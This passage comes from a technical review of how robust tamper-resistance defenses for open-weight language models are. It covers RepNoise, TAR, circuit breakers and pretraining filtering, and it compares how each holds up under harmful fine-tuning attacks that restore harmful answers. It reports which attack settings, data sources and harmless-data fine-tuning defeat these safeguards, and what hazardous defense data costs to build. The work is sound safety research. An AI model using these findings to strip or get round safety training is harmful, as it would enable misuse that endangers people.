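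On the two vehicle tasks, the protection that remained with synthetic images only delayed the attacker. SGR averages results from five points during the attacker's training, so a delay alone can affect it. At the last point, the classifier immunized with synthetic images recognized 33.0% of the cars in the Stanford test, the same share as the unprotected classifier. The classifier immunized with real photographs recognized 28.1%. On VMMRdb-196, the final figures were 15.3% with synthetic images, 14.7% with no protection and 10.8% with real photographs.

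The CONDNUM experiment tests the effect of data source more cleanly than the RepNoise experiments do, because it kept the categories the same and changed only where the pictures came from. HEx-PHI differs from BeaverTails in several ways, so its result can't isolate the effect of any one difference. The CONDNUM result shows that a defender can cover every category the attacker wants and still lose most of the protection because the examples come from a different source.

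However, Li and colleagues replaced the real images with synthetic ones and didn't try combining the two. Their result is a reason not to rely on generated data alone, but it doesn't show that adding generated data to a real collection is useless. Rosati and colleagues seem to mean this kind of addition when they recommend augmentation. Circuit breakers trained on generated text also resisted jailbreak prompts, though not fine-tuning.

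### Knowing the attack in advance

A defense may not always handle what the defender includes in training, although the HEx-PHI repair and the improvement of TAR during its development suggest that it can. In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the attacker's learning rate instead of the data. When the attacker used a higher rate than the defender had simulated, IMMA's average SGR fell from 20.0 to 6.8 and CLAMP's from 29.5 to 20.6. Immunizing the models again with the attacker's exact rate brought no improvement, with averages of 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP.

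This is probably because a higher learning rate makes the attack stronger as well as different, and these methods can't withstand the stronger attack even when they train against it. Similarly, if one harmful dataset is more effective at removing refusals than another, adding it to the defense data may not be enough. RepNoise's repair against HEx-PHI is encouraging because the defense then withstood the dataset that had broken it, but the evidence is thin.

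### From image captions to harmful questions

None of the four methods pushes representations towards noise, so these results don't measure how much RepNoise overfits. CONDNUM is the most similar to RepNoise because it also acts on a model's internal features. But its attacker leaves those features fixed and trains only a classifier on top, whereas harmful fine-tuning of a language model can change every layer.

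The defense data also differs greatly in size and variety. IMMA's defender has twenty pictures and one caption, or at most five, and the artist's name is an obvious feature for the defense to depend on. RepNoise's defender has 10,000 pairs with thousands of different questions and no single word comparable to the artist's name, which should make it harder for the defense to depend on one superficial feature.

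The format could still be such a feature. In Rosati and colleagues' sample from BeaverTails, the label "Question:" comes before the request and "Answer:" before the reply. Their toxic-text sample has different labels and an instruction to continue an incomplete prompt. The mask should keep RepNoise from acting on the labels directly, but they still influence the activations on the answer, so the defense could end up working best when those labels are present. Nothing in the loss penalizes this. Adding more questions with the same labels wouldn't help, just as adding more captions with the artist's name didn't.

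In IMMA, CONDNUM and RepNoise, the defender computes a loss on a limited sample and hopes that the effect will spread to the rest of the harmful capability. The image results make overfitting a more plausible explanation for RepNoise's failures, but they can't show how much of the HEx-PHI gap is due to overfitting. Li and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments on language models, where changing the form of the harmful requests in the attack data largely removed CLAMP's advantage over an unprotected model.

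Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, has found a similar dependence on format. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes a method, abbreviated RT, that reduced the probability of the targeted answers by 58.12% when the test questions resembled the training format. On the task that differed most from that format, the reduction was only 5%. That task required the same knowledge, but the model had to choose a label instead of writing out the answer. The proposed explanation is that training had suppressed the words of the answers, which did not include the labels.

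RepNoise also makes particular words less probable, but it acts on every layer, not only the final output. It is unknown whether this makes the defense less dependent on wording. The unlearning result is also only an analogy, because it comes from testing a model on a new format, whereas an attacker would train the model on that format.

### A newer defense against a different dataset

Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence that an immunized language model can resist harmful data from a source not used to immunize it. They immunized Llama-2-7B with 4,972 BeaverTails examples, then simulated a customer of a fine-tuning service who uploads 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful examples came from other parts of BeaverTails in some tests and from PureBad-100, a harmful dataset from Qi and colleagues, in others. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that the model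 answered harmfully when the other uploaded examples were math problems.

| Source of the harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | Immunized model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 15.59 | 2.20 |
| PureBad-100 | 11.30 | 2.48 |

Changing the dataset made almost no difference to the immunized model. Results were similar when the harmless part of the upload was movie reviews or news articles. Immunization cut the rate of harmful answers after the PureBad-100 attack from 15.79% to 2.73% with movie reviews and from 14.50% to 2.96% with news articles.

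This is a counterexample to the claim that immunization protects only against data like the defense data, and it didn't require a more varied corpus. The method itself may overfit less. But the attack was mild, with nine harmless examples for every harmful one. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked with only harmful BeaverTails examples, the immunized model gave harmful answers to 50.21% of the questions after 50 passes through the data, even though the defense and attack data came from the same dataset. They did not report the PureBad-100 test in that harsher setting. A model may stay safe under a weak attack wherever the attack data comes from, so the mild attack shows less about protection against unfamiliar data than a strong one would.

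Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, used much stronger attacks on open-weight models. Their nine attacks include fine-tuning on multilingual data and on harmful requests in an altered style. They tested 21 models, five of them defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including circuit breakers and TAR. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that didn't reduce the model's general knowledge score by more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack.

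None of the five defenses withstood a determined search for a successful attack, but the maximum damage over nine attacks doesn't separate the effect of a new language or style from that of well-chosen training settings. RepNoise was not among the defenses tested. To measure the effect of language alone, an experimenter could attack a RepNoise model with BeaverTails examples and then with translations of them, keeping the settings fixed, and do the same to an undefended model. The same comparison could be made with paraphrases and new prompt labels.

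### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

A direct test on RepNoise would keep the size of the defense set fixed and vary the number of sources. The defender could train one version on 10,000 pairs from a single dataset, and others on 10,000 pairs drawn equally from two, four and eight datasets, each with a different question format and writer of harmful answers. The attacker would always use a dataset that no version had trained on. Because RepNoise's results vary so much with the random seed, each version would need several runs and a check that the model still writes fluently.

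If missing data is the problem, the harmfulness score should fall as the number of sources grows. If the defense overfits in a way that more data can't fix, the score should stay near that of an undefended model even with eight sources. Based on the image experiments, uneven improvement seems most likely, with large gains when a new source lacks a feature the defense had relied on and little or no gain otherwise. A defender might then need only a few sources, as long as they lack different features that the defense would otherwise rely on.

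## What it costs to assemble harmful training data

A defender who wants defense data from several sources needs paired examples from each. None of the three datasets in the RepNoise experiments came with these pairs, so Rosati and colleagues had a model write the missing text. This was easy for everyday harms such as pickpocketing, but it is much harder for subjects such as biological weapons, where the text is dangerous to collect.

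### Making the pairs

BeaverTails needed the least work because it already had harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues kept only unsafe questions with unsafe answers, had Llama-2-7b-Chat answer the same questions, and used their harmfulness classifier to check that the new answers were safe. This reduced the dataset's 333,963 labels to 18,106 pairs. They don't report how much data each step removed. The classifier probably rejected few of Llama's answers, since its answers to such questions scored only 0.05 on average.

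For toxicity, they kept the DecodingTrust openings that had toxic continuations and had Llama continue the same openings to produce the safe half of each pair. These safe continuations aren't refusals. In the paper's example, the opening is a crude remark about caring what your family thinks of your career, and Llama continues it with polite encouragement.

The table compares these pairs with those for HEx-PHI, where a model wrote both halves.

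| Dataset | Harmful half | Safe half | Check | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B's answers, from the dataset | Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals and warnings | Classifier | 18,106 |
| DecodingTrust | Toxic continuations, from the dataset | Llama-2-7b-Chat's continuations | None reported | 351 |
| HEx-PHI | Answers by a Llama model fine-tuned on BeaverTails | Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals | By hand | 330 |

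For HEx-PHI, the researchers needed one harmful dataset to produce another. This only works for harms that the model generating the data knows about. A small model from 2023 can describe a theft, but its instructions for making a chemical weapon would probably be wrong. A more capable model might get them right, but the defender would then have built a model that gives correct weapon instructions, which is what the defense is supposed to prevent.

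Checking by hand is also hard to scale up. At a minute per answer, reading the 660 answers required for HEx-PHI would take 11 hours, and reading both halves of 10,000 pairs would take 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. A language model can do the checking instead. Rosati and colleagues put the cost of running Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge on one set of answers to their test questions at about $25 in 2024. At the same price per answer, checking the 10,000 pairs would cost about $1,500.

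The safe half of the data can also be hard to assemble, because it depends on the model refusing harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues also tried RepNoise on malicious code but gave up because the models they started from didn't refuse to write it. A defender in that position would first have to use safety training to teach the model to refuse.

### Why the examples come in pairs

RepNoise needs pairs of harmful and safe texts because its mask locates the question by comparing the two. The table gives harmfulness scores after all six attacks for two versions of RepNoise, one without the mask and one without both the mask and the layer-by-layer ascent.

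| Attack | No defense | Full RepNoise | Without the mask | Without mask or layer-wise ascent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Lowest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Middle rate, 1,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Middle rate, 10,000 examples | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Highest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
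| Highest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Without the mask, the defense failed against the strongest attack, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.12 for the full method. It also failed against 1,000 examples at the middle learning rate, but withstood 1,000 at the highest rate, which is a stronger attack. Removing the mask therefore seems to make the method less reliable rather than uniformly weaker. Even that is uncertain, because the full method's score against the strongest attack also varied widely with the random seed.

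The experiment also kept the pairs and removed only the mask, so it doesn't show that a defender needs pairs. In question answering, a program could mask everything before the answer without a second text to compare. Rosati and colleagues report that defenses were "much more fragile" without paired refusals, but they give no figures. The benefit may come from training on both answers to the same question, not from the mask. Researchers could test this by masking questions by position and taking the safe answers from unrelated questions. If that worked as well, defense data would be simpler to collect.

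### The price of computing

Computing costs very little compared with the data. Training RepNoise on 10,000 pairs took an average of 1 hour and 52 minutes on four Nvidia A40 GPUs. Rosati and colleagues estimate that renting the GPUs for this long costs 2.80 Canadian dollars, or about two US dollars. The attack costs even less, since fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples took 26 minutes, less than a quarter of the time. The defense takes longer largely because it applies the output head to every layer in turn.

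The $2.80 covers one training run with settings already known to work. To find those settings, Rosati and colleagues searched over five values of α, six of β, seven learning rates and three different numbers of passes through the data. Trying every combination would take 630 runs and cost about 4,100 Canadian dollars at the same rate, not counting any test attacks. The method is sensitive enough to these settings that they searched again for each new model, though over only 30 combinations.

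Even the full search would cost far less than having experts write hazardous material. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 per question. (Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a version with 3,668 questions.) This figure is only a rough guide to the cost of training examples, because it is for short test questions. An expert would presumably take longer to write a full answer on the same subjects.

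### Text that is dangerous to collect

The main obstacle, which money doesn't remove, is that a collection of the most hazardous knowledge would itself help an attacker. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. The team removed questions that its experts flagged as sensitive, and two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. The team also had the benchmark assessed under US export controls, which restrict the sharing of some weapons-related information.

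The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them to test whether the safer material was an adequate substitute. They applied an unlearning method called CUT, which changes a model's activations on hazardous text to resemble those of a novice in the subject. CUT lowered one model's accuracy on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and another's from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Both models did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

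A defender may therefore not need the most dangerous text to protect against it, which would remove much of the problem. But the private questions came from the same project as the public ones, so this test resembles the one on withheld BeaverTails categories more than the one on HEx-PHI. It also measured only what the models could answer, and nobody fine-tuned them on the withheld material.

Tamirisa and colleagues used a different substitute for each subject. For biology, they had a language model sort passages from the Pile by whether they were about cell biology, which gave 7,558 passages to suppress and 42,426 to preserve. This method is cheap, but most cell biology is harmless. For cybersecurity, they collected about 18,000 public write-ups of hacking competitions. For chemistry, they used a private dataset of hazardous text.

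Keeping a dataset private is sensible when the text is dangerous, but it makes the defense harder to evaluate. An outside researcher who attacks the chemistry version of TAR can't tell how closely the attack data resembles the defense data. If the defense holds, the protection may extend to new sources, or the two datasets may be nearly the same.

Withholding data can also hinder replication. Rosati and colleagues couldn't get Qi and colleagues' harmful examples, so they repeated the attack with BeaverTails data. The attack barely worked, and they could only suggest that the different data might be why.

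The same harmful data can be used to train a defense and to attack it, as in the main RepNoise experiments, so publishing a defense dataset can help attackers. How much it helps depends on the subject. For ordinary harmful requests, another public dataset probably adds little risk, because BeaverTails is already public and fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

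It is less clear how hard it is to assemble training data on weapons. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they consider it unclear whether obtaining the data is a serious obstacle for attackers. If it is, a well-organized defense dataset would be among the most useful things an attacker could get. Otherwise, keeping the dataset secret protects little and mostly makes defenses harder to check.

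### Harmful text in the harmless data

The harmless half of the defense data also needs checking. After releasing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that one of its supposedly harmless datasets, Magpie-Align, contained a significant amount of the hazardous content TAR was meant to suppress. Magpie-Align is a large collection of instructions and answers generated by a language model.

TAR uses the harmless data to preserve the model's other abilities. For a harmless text x, the loss is

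retain loss = L(x) + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where L is the ordinary loss for predicting the text, h stands for the model's activations, and h₀ for those of a reference copy. Lowering this loss keeps the model good at predicting x and keeps its activations close to the reference. If x is about hazardous biology, this part of the training preserves what the rest is trying to suppress.

The contamination left the model vulnerable to certain prompts, which could still draw out hazardous knowledge without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the dataset and trained new models with the same method and settings. The vulnerability disappeared, which is good evidence that the contaminated data caused it. They don't report whether the contamination also weakened TAR's resistance to fine-tuning.

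Li, Pan and colleagues had a related problem with CUT. They had collected harmless biology and computer security text for the model to retain, but found that CUT worked better with general text from Wikipedia. They wanted to avoid reteaching the model the hazardous knowledge through closely related text. But the model also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. A defender has to choose harmless data close enough to the hazardous subject to protect legitimate knowledge, but not so close that it restores what the defense removes.

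RepNoise could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the classifier had wrongly passed 1% of Llama's answers, the 10,000 safe answers would include 100 harmful ones, and the harmless loss would make the model more likely to produce those. The other 9,900 would probably outweigh them. Rosati and colleagues report checking the HEx-PHI refusals by hand, but they don't report doing so for BeaverTails.

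### Filtering the original training data

A developer who trains a model from scratch can leave out hazardous text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could be useful for weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with the hazardous documents filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biological-threat text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

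Filtering doesn't require harmful answers or pairs, but developers still need examples to identify what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, which researchers have to apply to use. A language model extracted key terms from these documents, and a program flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. More than 90% of training documents passed without further review.

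A classifier could then screen the flagged documents more closely. Its training set contained 198,184 documents, including hazardous and ordinary biology texts that experts had labeled. The ordinary texts matter because a classifier whose only biology examples were hazardous might classify all biology as hazardous.

The experts' labels mainly kept harmless text from being filtered out. In the last stage of training, which used a higher share of specialized documents, the term list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. A developer willing to lose more harmless biology text could therefore filter with the term list alone, but would still need hazardous documents or an expert to produce it.

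The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or nearly 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 7.5 GPU-hours on older hardware for one RepNoise run. Even so, the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. But a developer who has already trained a model would have to retrain it from scratch.

The results may also depend on the data used to build the filter. Li, Pan and colleagues built their biology collection from papers used to write the WMDP questions. The filter's key terms appear to come from that collection, and O'Brien and colleagues measured its effect with WMDP questions, so it might do less well on hazardous biology from other papers. But terms as general as "pathogen" probably match text well beyond the original documents, so the filter may depend less on its examples than RepNoise does.

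Filtering isn't a replacement for RepNoise on ordinary harmful requests. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when the target is a simpler tendency, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. BeaverTails and DecodingTrust mostly cover such tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

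## How far the reported protection can be trusted

RepNoise's failures on new data are evidence of narrow protection only if it works reliably on data similar to its training data. If it often fails there too, a high harmfulness score after a HEx-PHI attack may mean that the defense is weak in general. The original experiments can't show how reliable it is on such data, because nearly every score comes from a single run.

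In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the attacks on RepNoise and TAR. They attacked the defended models that the original teams had published, so their results can't be due to errors in reimplementing the defenses. They also mostly used attacks that the original papers claimed to withstand. Rosati and colleagues had already reported that a higher learning rate defeats RepNoise, so another such attack would have shown little.

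### Retests of RepNoise on BeaverTails

In the first retest, Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the original code, training settings, attack data and scoring classifier. Their only change was to shuffle the attack examples. The original code presented the examples in a fixed order and always picked the most probable next token when generating answers, so repeating an attack gave the same score every time. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, but at the two higher learning rates the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

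The worst run matters most for security because an attacker can try again. If an attack succeeds in a third of runs, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. An attack with 10,000 examples took less than half an hour on the hardware that Rosati and colleagues used.

For the second retest, Qi and colleagues replaced the original training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and the defended model ended up as harmful as the undefended one. The original program computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding added to make examples the same length, while the replacement computed it only on the answer. Training partly on padding probably makes an attack weaker than its number of examples suggests. The replacement also generated test answers with some randomness, but this is unlikely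 to matter much, since Rosati and colleagues had found almost no difference between generating answers with and without randomness.

Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test questions, which Rosati and colleagues describe as unseen, also appeared in the data used for defense and attack. The overlap could have favored either side, because the defender had trained the model to refuse those questions and the attacker had trained it to answer them.

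They therefore assembled 4,986 harmful BeaverTails examples that were not in the defense data, and 699 test questions used in neither the defense nor the attack. Where a question had several answers, they kept the most harmful one, which may have made the attack data somewhat stronger. With the Hugging Face program, they found no significant difference between the models with and without RepNoise, whether the attacker used 1,000 examples or all 4,986.

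This is a cleaner version of the "Half" test of whether protection transfers. In the "Half" test, RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.12 against 5,000 unseen examples. Here the protection disappeared, even though the attack data came from the same dataset and covered the same types of harm as the defense data. Qi and colleagues did not repeat the attacks that used withheld types of harm, but those attacks were also run with the original program, so their low scores deserve the same suspicion.

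### Fine-tuning on harmless text

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 examples with no harmful content. One set of examples taught the model to act as an obedient assistant, and another consisted of ordinary instructions. They tested the model with questions from BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench (450 harmful instructions in 45 categories). It largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions.

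HEx-PHI supplied only test questions here, so the result doesn't show what happens when an attacker trains on HEx-PHI. It does count against the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information from the model. Harmless examples can't teach a model how to pick pockets, so if it can explain this after training on them, the information must have remained in the model after RepNoise.

The same team found a similar problem with the version of TAR that protects against hazardous biology use. They fine-tuned it on harmless text from the Pile, which TAR's designers had選 chosen as material the model should keep handling well. Accuracy on hazardous-biology questions largely recovered, whether the team used the original training program or the Hugging Face one. The defender had trained on this kind of text, so unfamiliar data is unlikely to explain the failure. However, the attack also changed the learning-rate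 schedule, and the same change made attacks with hazardous text more reliable, so the harmless text might not have been enough under the original settings.

TAR was also sensitive to the order of the attack data. Qi and colleagues reran three attacks from the original paper, which had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third brought accuracy to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the highest accuracy was above 60% for all three, close to that of the undefended model.

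Changing the prompt template exposed a weakness in the first published TAR model, even before any fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions in the benchmark's plain format, which is about what guessing would give. Accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answer from the model's reply. The second TAR model, which Tamirisa and colleagues trained after cleaning their data, did not show this increase.

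That second model had other problems. It gave garbled replies to questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its accuracy on grade-school math problems was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. A low score on hazardous questions is less impressive from a model that has lost so much else. (The changed template was a test of TAR only, so it isn't evidence about RepNoise.)

### Three seeds, one success

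Rosati and colleagues had already found some of this instability. They trained the main BeaverTails defense with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and attacked each version in three ways. These are the harmfulness scores.

| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle rate, 1,000 examples | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Highest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
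| Highest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Under the strongest attack, RepNoise held with one seed and failed with the other two. The original attack code had no randomness, so the seed probably changed the defense itself, for example by changing the noise vectors it drew. Qi and colleagues instead kept one defended model and varied the attack. RepNoise therefore seems to be unstable both when the defense is rerun and when the attack varies, and an experiment that repeats only the attack would miss the first kind of instability.

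The paper's text is inconsistent with this table. In a passage on stronger attacks, Rosati and colleagues write that with seed 17 the defense withstood 10,000 examples at every learning rate low enough to leave the model fluent, and even three passes through the data at the highest rate in the table. In the table, the defense with that seed fails after one pass, even with only 1,000 examples. They also write that with seed 7 the defense failed at the highest rate but not at lower ones, which is consistent with the table. Swapping the two seed labels wouldn't resolve the discrepancy, because in the table the defense didn't survive the strongest attack with either seed. Perhaps the passage describes an earlier version of the defense.

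The main results all use seed 42, which Rosati and colleagues say they picked at random and did not optimize. But they searched for training settings, apparently with that seed, and kept the ones that worked. Such a search tends to find settings that happen to work well with the seed used. Neighboring settings did much worse. The score after the strongest attack (lower is better) was 0.12 when β, the weight on the noise term, was 0.001, but 0.38 when β was ten times larger and 0.75 when it was ten times smaller.

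### What remains of the HEx-PHI comparison

The HEx-PHI experiment has several of these weaknesses. Rosati and colleagues ran it with a Hugging Face trainer instead of their own program, and they report one score per condition. Qi and colleagues found no protection on BeaverTails with a trainer from the same software library. With this trainer, any effective harmful data, including more BeaverTails data, might therefore produce a score like the 0.74 reported after the HEx-PHI attack. The score of 0.06 after the BeaverTails attack doesn't rule this out, because that attack may have been too weak to harm even an undefended model.

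The repair, in which 230 additional HEx-PHI examples lowered the score to 0.01, also looks less certain. Suppose the extra examples made no difference and RepNoise holds one time in three, as it did across the seeds under the strongest attack. The probability that the first model fails and the repaired one holds would then be 2/3 × 1/3, or 22%. This estimate is rough because the one-in-three rate comes from three runs of a different attack, but it is high enough that one run of each model can't establish that the added data closed the gap.

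The retests make the gap between old and new data look smaller because they lower the estimate of protection on the old data. They are not evidence that RepNoise protects against HEx-PHI.

The experiment with toxic text is better evidence of data dependence, because each defense resisted attacks that used its own data at three learning rates, and the BeaverTails defense failed against toxic text at all three. But the three attacks in each row started from the same defended model, so they are not independent tests. The defenses may also have had an advantage against matched attacks that they lacked against mismatched ones, if Rosati and colleagues chose the settings by how well a model resisted its own kind of attack.

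### Relearning and tampering tests in 2026

Newer tests include more defenses and more runs. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the February 2026 paper on SpecDef, takes models that earlier teams had defended against hazardous biology and trains them on 1,020 multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. Training stops when accuracy on 255 other questions passes 60%, when the model's perplexity doubles, or after 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three seeds, with the final accuracy in brackets, at three of the five learning rates.

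| Model | Accuracy before | Lowest rate | Second-lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 10 (60.9%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 33 (60.9%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (61.8%) |

At the second-lowest rate, the RepNoise model's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 62.9% in 40 steps, while the undefended model needed 30. The step counts look like averages of multiples of ten, so this difference may be only one interval between accuracy checks. RepNoise delayed the attack at the lowest rate, where its accuracy was still 46.8% after 510 steps, while the undefended model passed 60% after 93. TAR delayed the attack more than RepNoise at every rate. But an attacker can choose the rate, so a delay at only some rates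 provides little security.

The comparison measures more than relearning. The undefended model also improved, from 48.2% to over 60%, so the training probably taught the models something about answering this kind of question as well as biology. That might explain why a model from O'Brien and colleagues' filtering project passed 60% after an average of 126 steps at the highest rate, although their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on biological-threat text. Some defenders may have used running text instead of multiple-choice questions, in which case the attack also changed the format of the data.

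Still, the SpecDef team, which included several of RepNoise's developers, concludes that none of the earlier methods it compared withstands ordinary fine-tuning once the learning rate varies. The team also reports that neither RepNoise nor TAR withstands harmful fine-tuning under the same condition.

TamperBench left out RepNoise but covered several other methods that work on representations. Hossain and colleagues downloaded models defended with circuit breakers, TAR, contrastive representation learning (which builds on circuit breakers), and LAT and ReFAT (which disturb a model's activations during safety training). Averaged over the malicious attacks, the model with contrastive representation learning scored 0.85 for harmfulness, the same as the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It did better than the undefended model after fine-tuning on harmless data, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.35. TAR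 lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack its accuracy on a difficult knowledge test was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models, using each method's default settings. Contrastive representation learning, Booster and SDD all ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In tests by SDD's designers, by contrast, the rate of fully harmful answers stayed at zero. Targeted Vaccine cut the Llama models' accuracy on the knowledge test from 38–46% to 7–9%, and most of the harmfulness still returned after attacks.

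Some defenses did work against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After a search for better defense settings, Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. So these methods may reduce accidental damage from a few bad examples in a customer's data, even if they can't stop a deliberate attack.

Given these results, the simplest explanation for many failures on unfamiliar data is that the protection is fragile in general. The results don't rule out data dependence, because Hossain and colleagues varied the attack settings along with the data.

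### Crossing every defense with every attack

A test that separates the two explanations would pair every defense dataset with every attack dataset. Four datasets, each used for both defense and attack, would give 16 combinations. All of them would use the same number of examples, training program and settings. The experimenter would repeat each combination with several seeds for the defense and several for the attack, and would run the same attacks on an undefended model as a control.

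The experimenter would also have to keep each question in only one of the defense, attack and test sets, and check that low scores don't come from the model producing gibberish. Ideally, they would choose the defense settings using a fifth dataset, so that the search gives matched combinations no advantage.

For each combination, protection P is the undefended model's average score minus the defended model's. With two datasets, A and B, a simple measure of data dependence is

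data dependence = [(P for A against A + P for B against B) − (P for A against B + P for B against A)] / 2

where "A against B" means that the defender trained on A and the attacker on B. If A is simply better defense data, it raises one matched and one mismatched value equally, and the effect cancels. The same happens if B is a weaker attack. The following scores are invented, with three seeds for each combination and the same undefended models in both scenarios.

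| Defense data | Attack data | If protection depends on the data | If the defense is fragile in general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A | 0.74, 0.76, 0.75 | 0.74, 0.76, 0.75 |
| None | B | 0.72, 0.70, 0.74 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.74 |
| A | A | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.11, 0.75, 0.76 |
| A | B | 0.70, 0.66, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.12, 0.71 |
| B | A | 0.69, 0.73, 0.71 | 0.74, 0.75, 0.13 |
| B | B | 0.09, 0.13, 0.11 | 0.73, 0.10, 0.64 |

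In the first scenario, average protection is 0.63 and 0.61 for the matched combinations and 0.04 for both mismatched ones, so data dependence is 0.58. In the second, the matched values are 0.21 and 0.23 and the mismatched ones are both 0.21, so data dependence is only 0.01. But if an experimenter in the second scenario ran only the first seed of the defense trained on A, they would see protection of 0.11 against A and 0.70 against B, and would probably conclude that protection depends on the data.

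The same formula gives 0.57 for the BeaverTails and DecodingTrust experiment at the highest learning rate. That looks like strong data dependence, but each combination was run only once, and the scores come from two different tools.

The undefended scores cancel out of the formula, but the test still needs them. If an attack leaves even an undefended model harmless, as the small BeaverTails attack did, a low score for the defended model doesn't show that the defense worked. If the attack is so strong that every defended model fails, protection is zero everywhere and so is the measured data dependence, even if protection against weaker attacks depends heavily on the data. The experimenter should therefore repeat the whole grid at several attack strengths, including at least one that the defense usually withstands when the defense and attack data match.

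With four datasets and five seeds each for defense and attack, the grid needs 20 defense runs, 400 attacks on defended models and 20 on undefended ones. At the 2024 prices that Rosati and colleagues give, the computing would cost about 640 Canadian dollars for one attack strength, not counting generating and scoring the answers. Each further strength would cost slightly less because the defenses would not need retraining.
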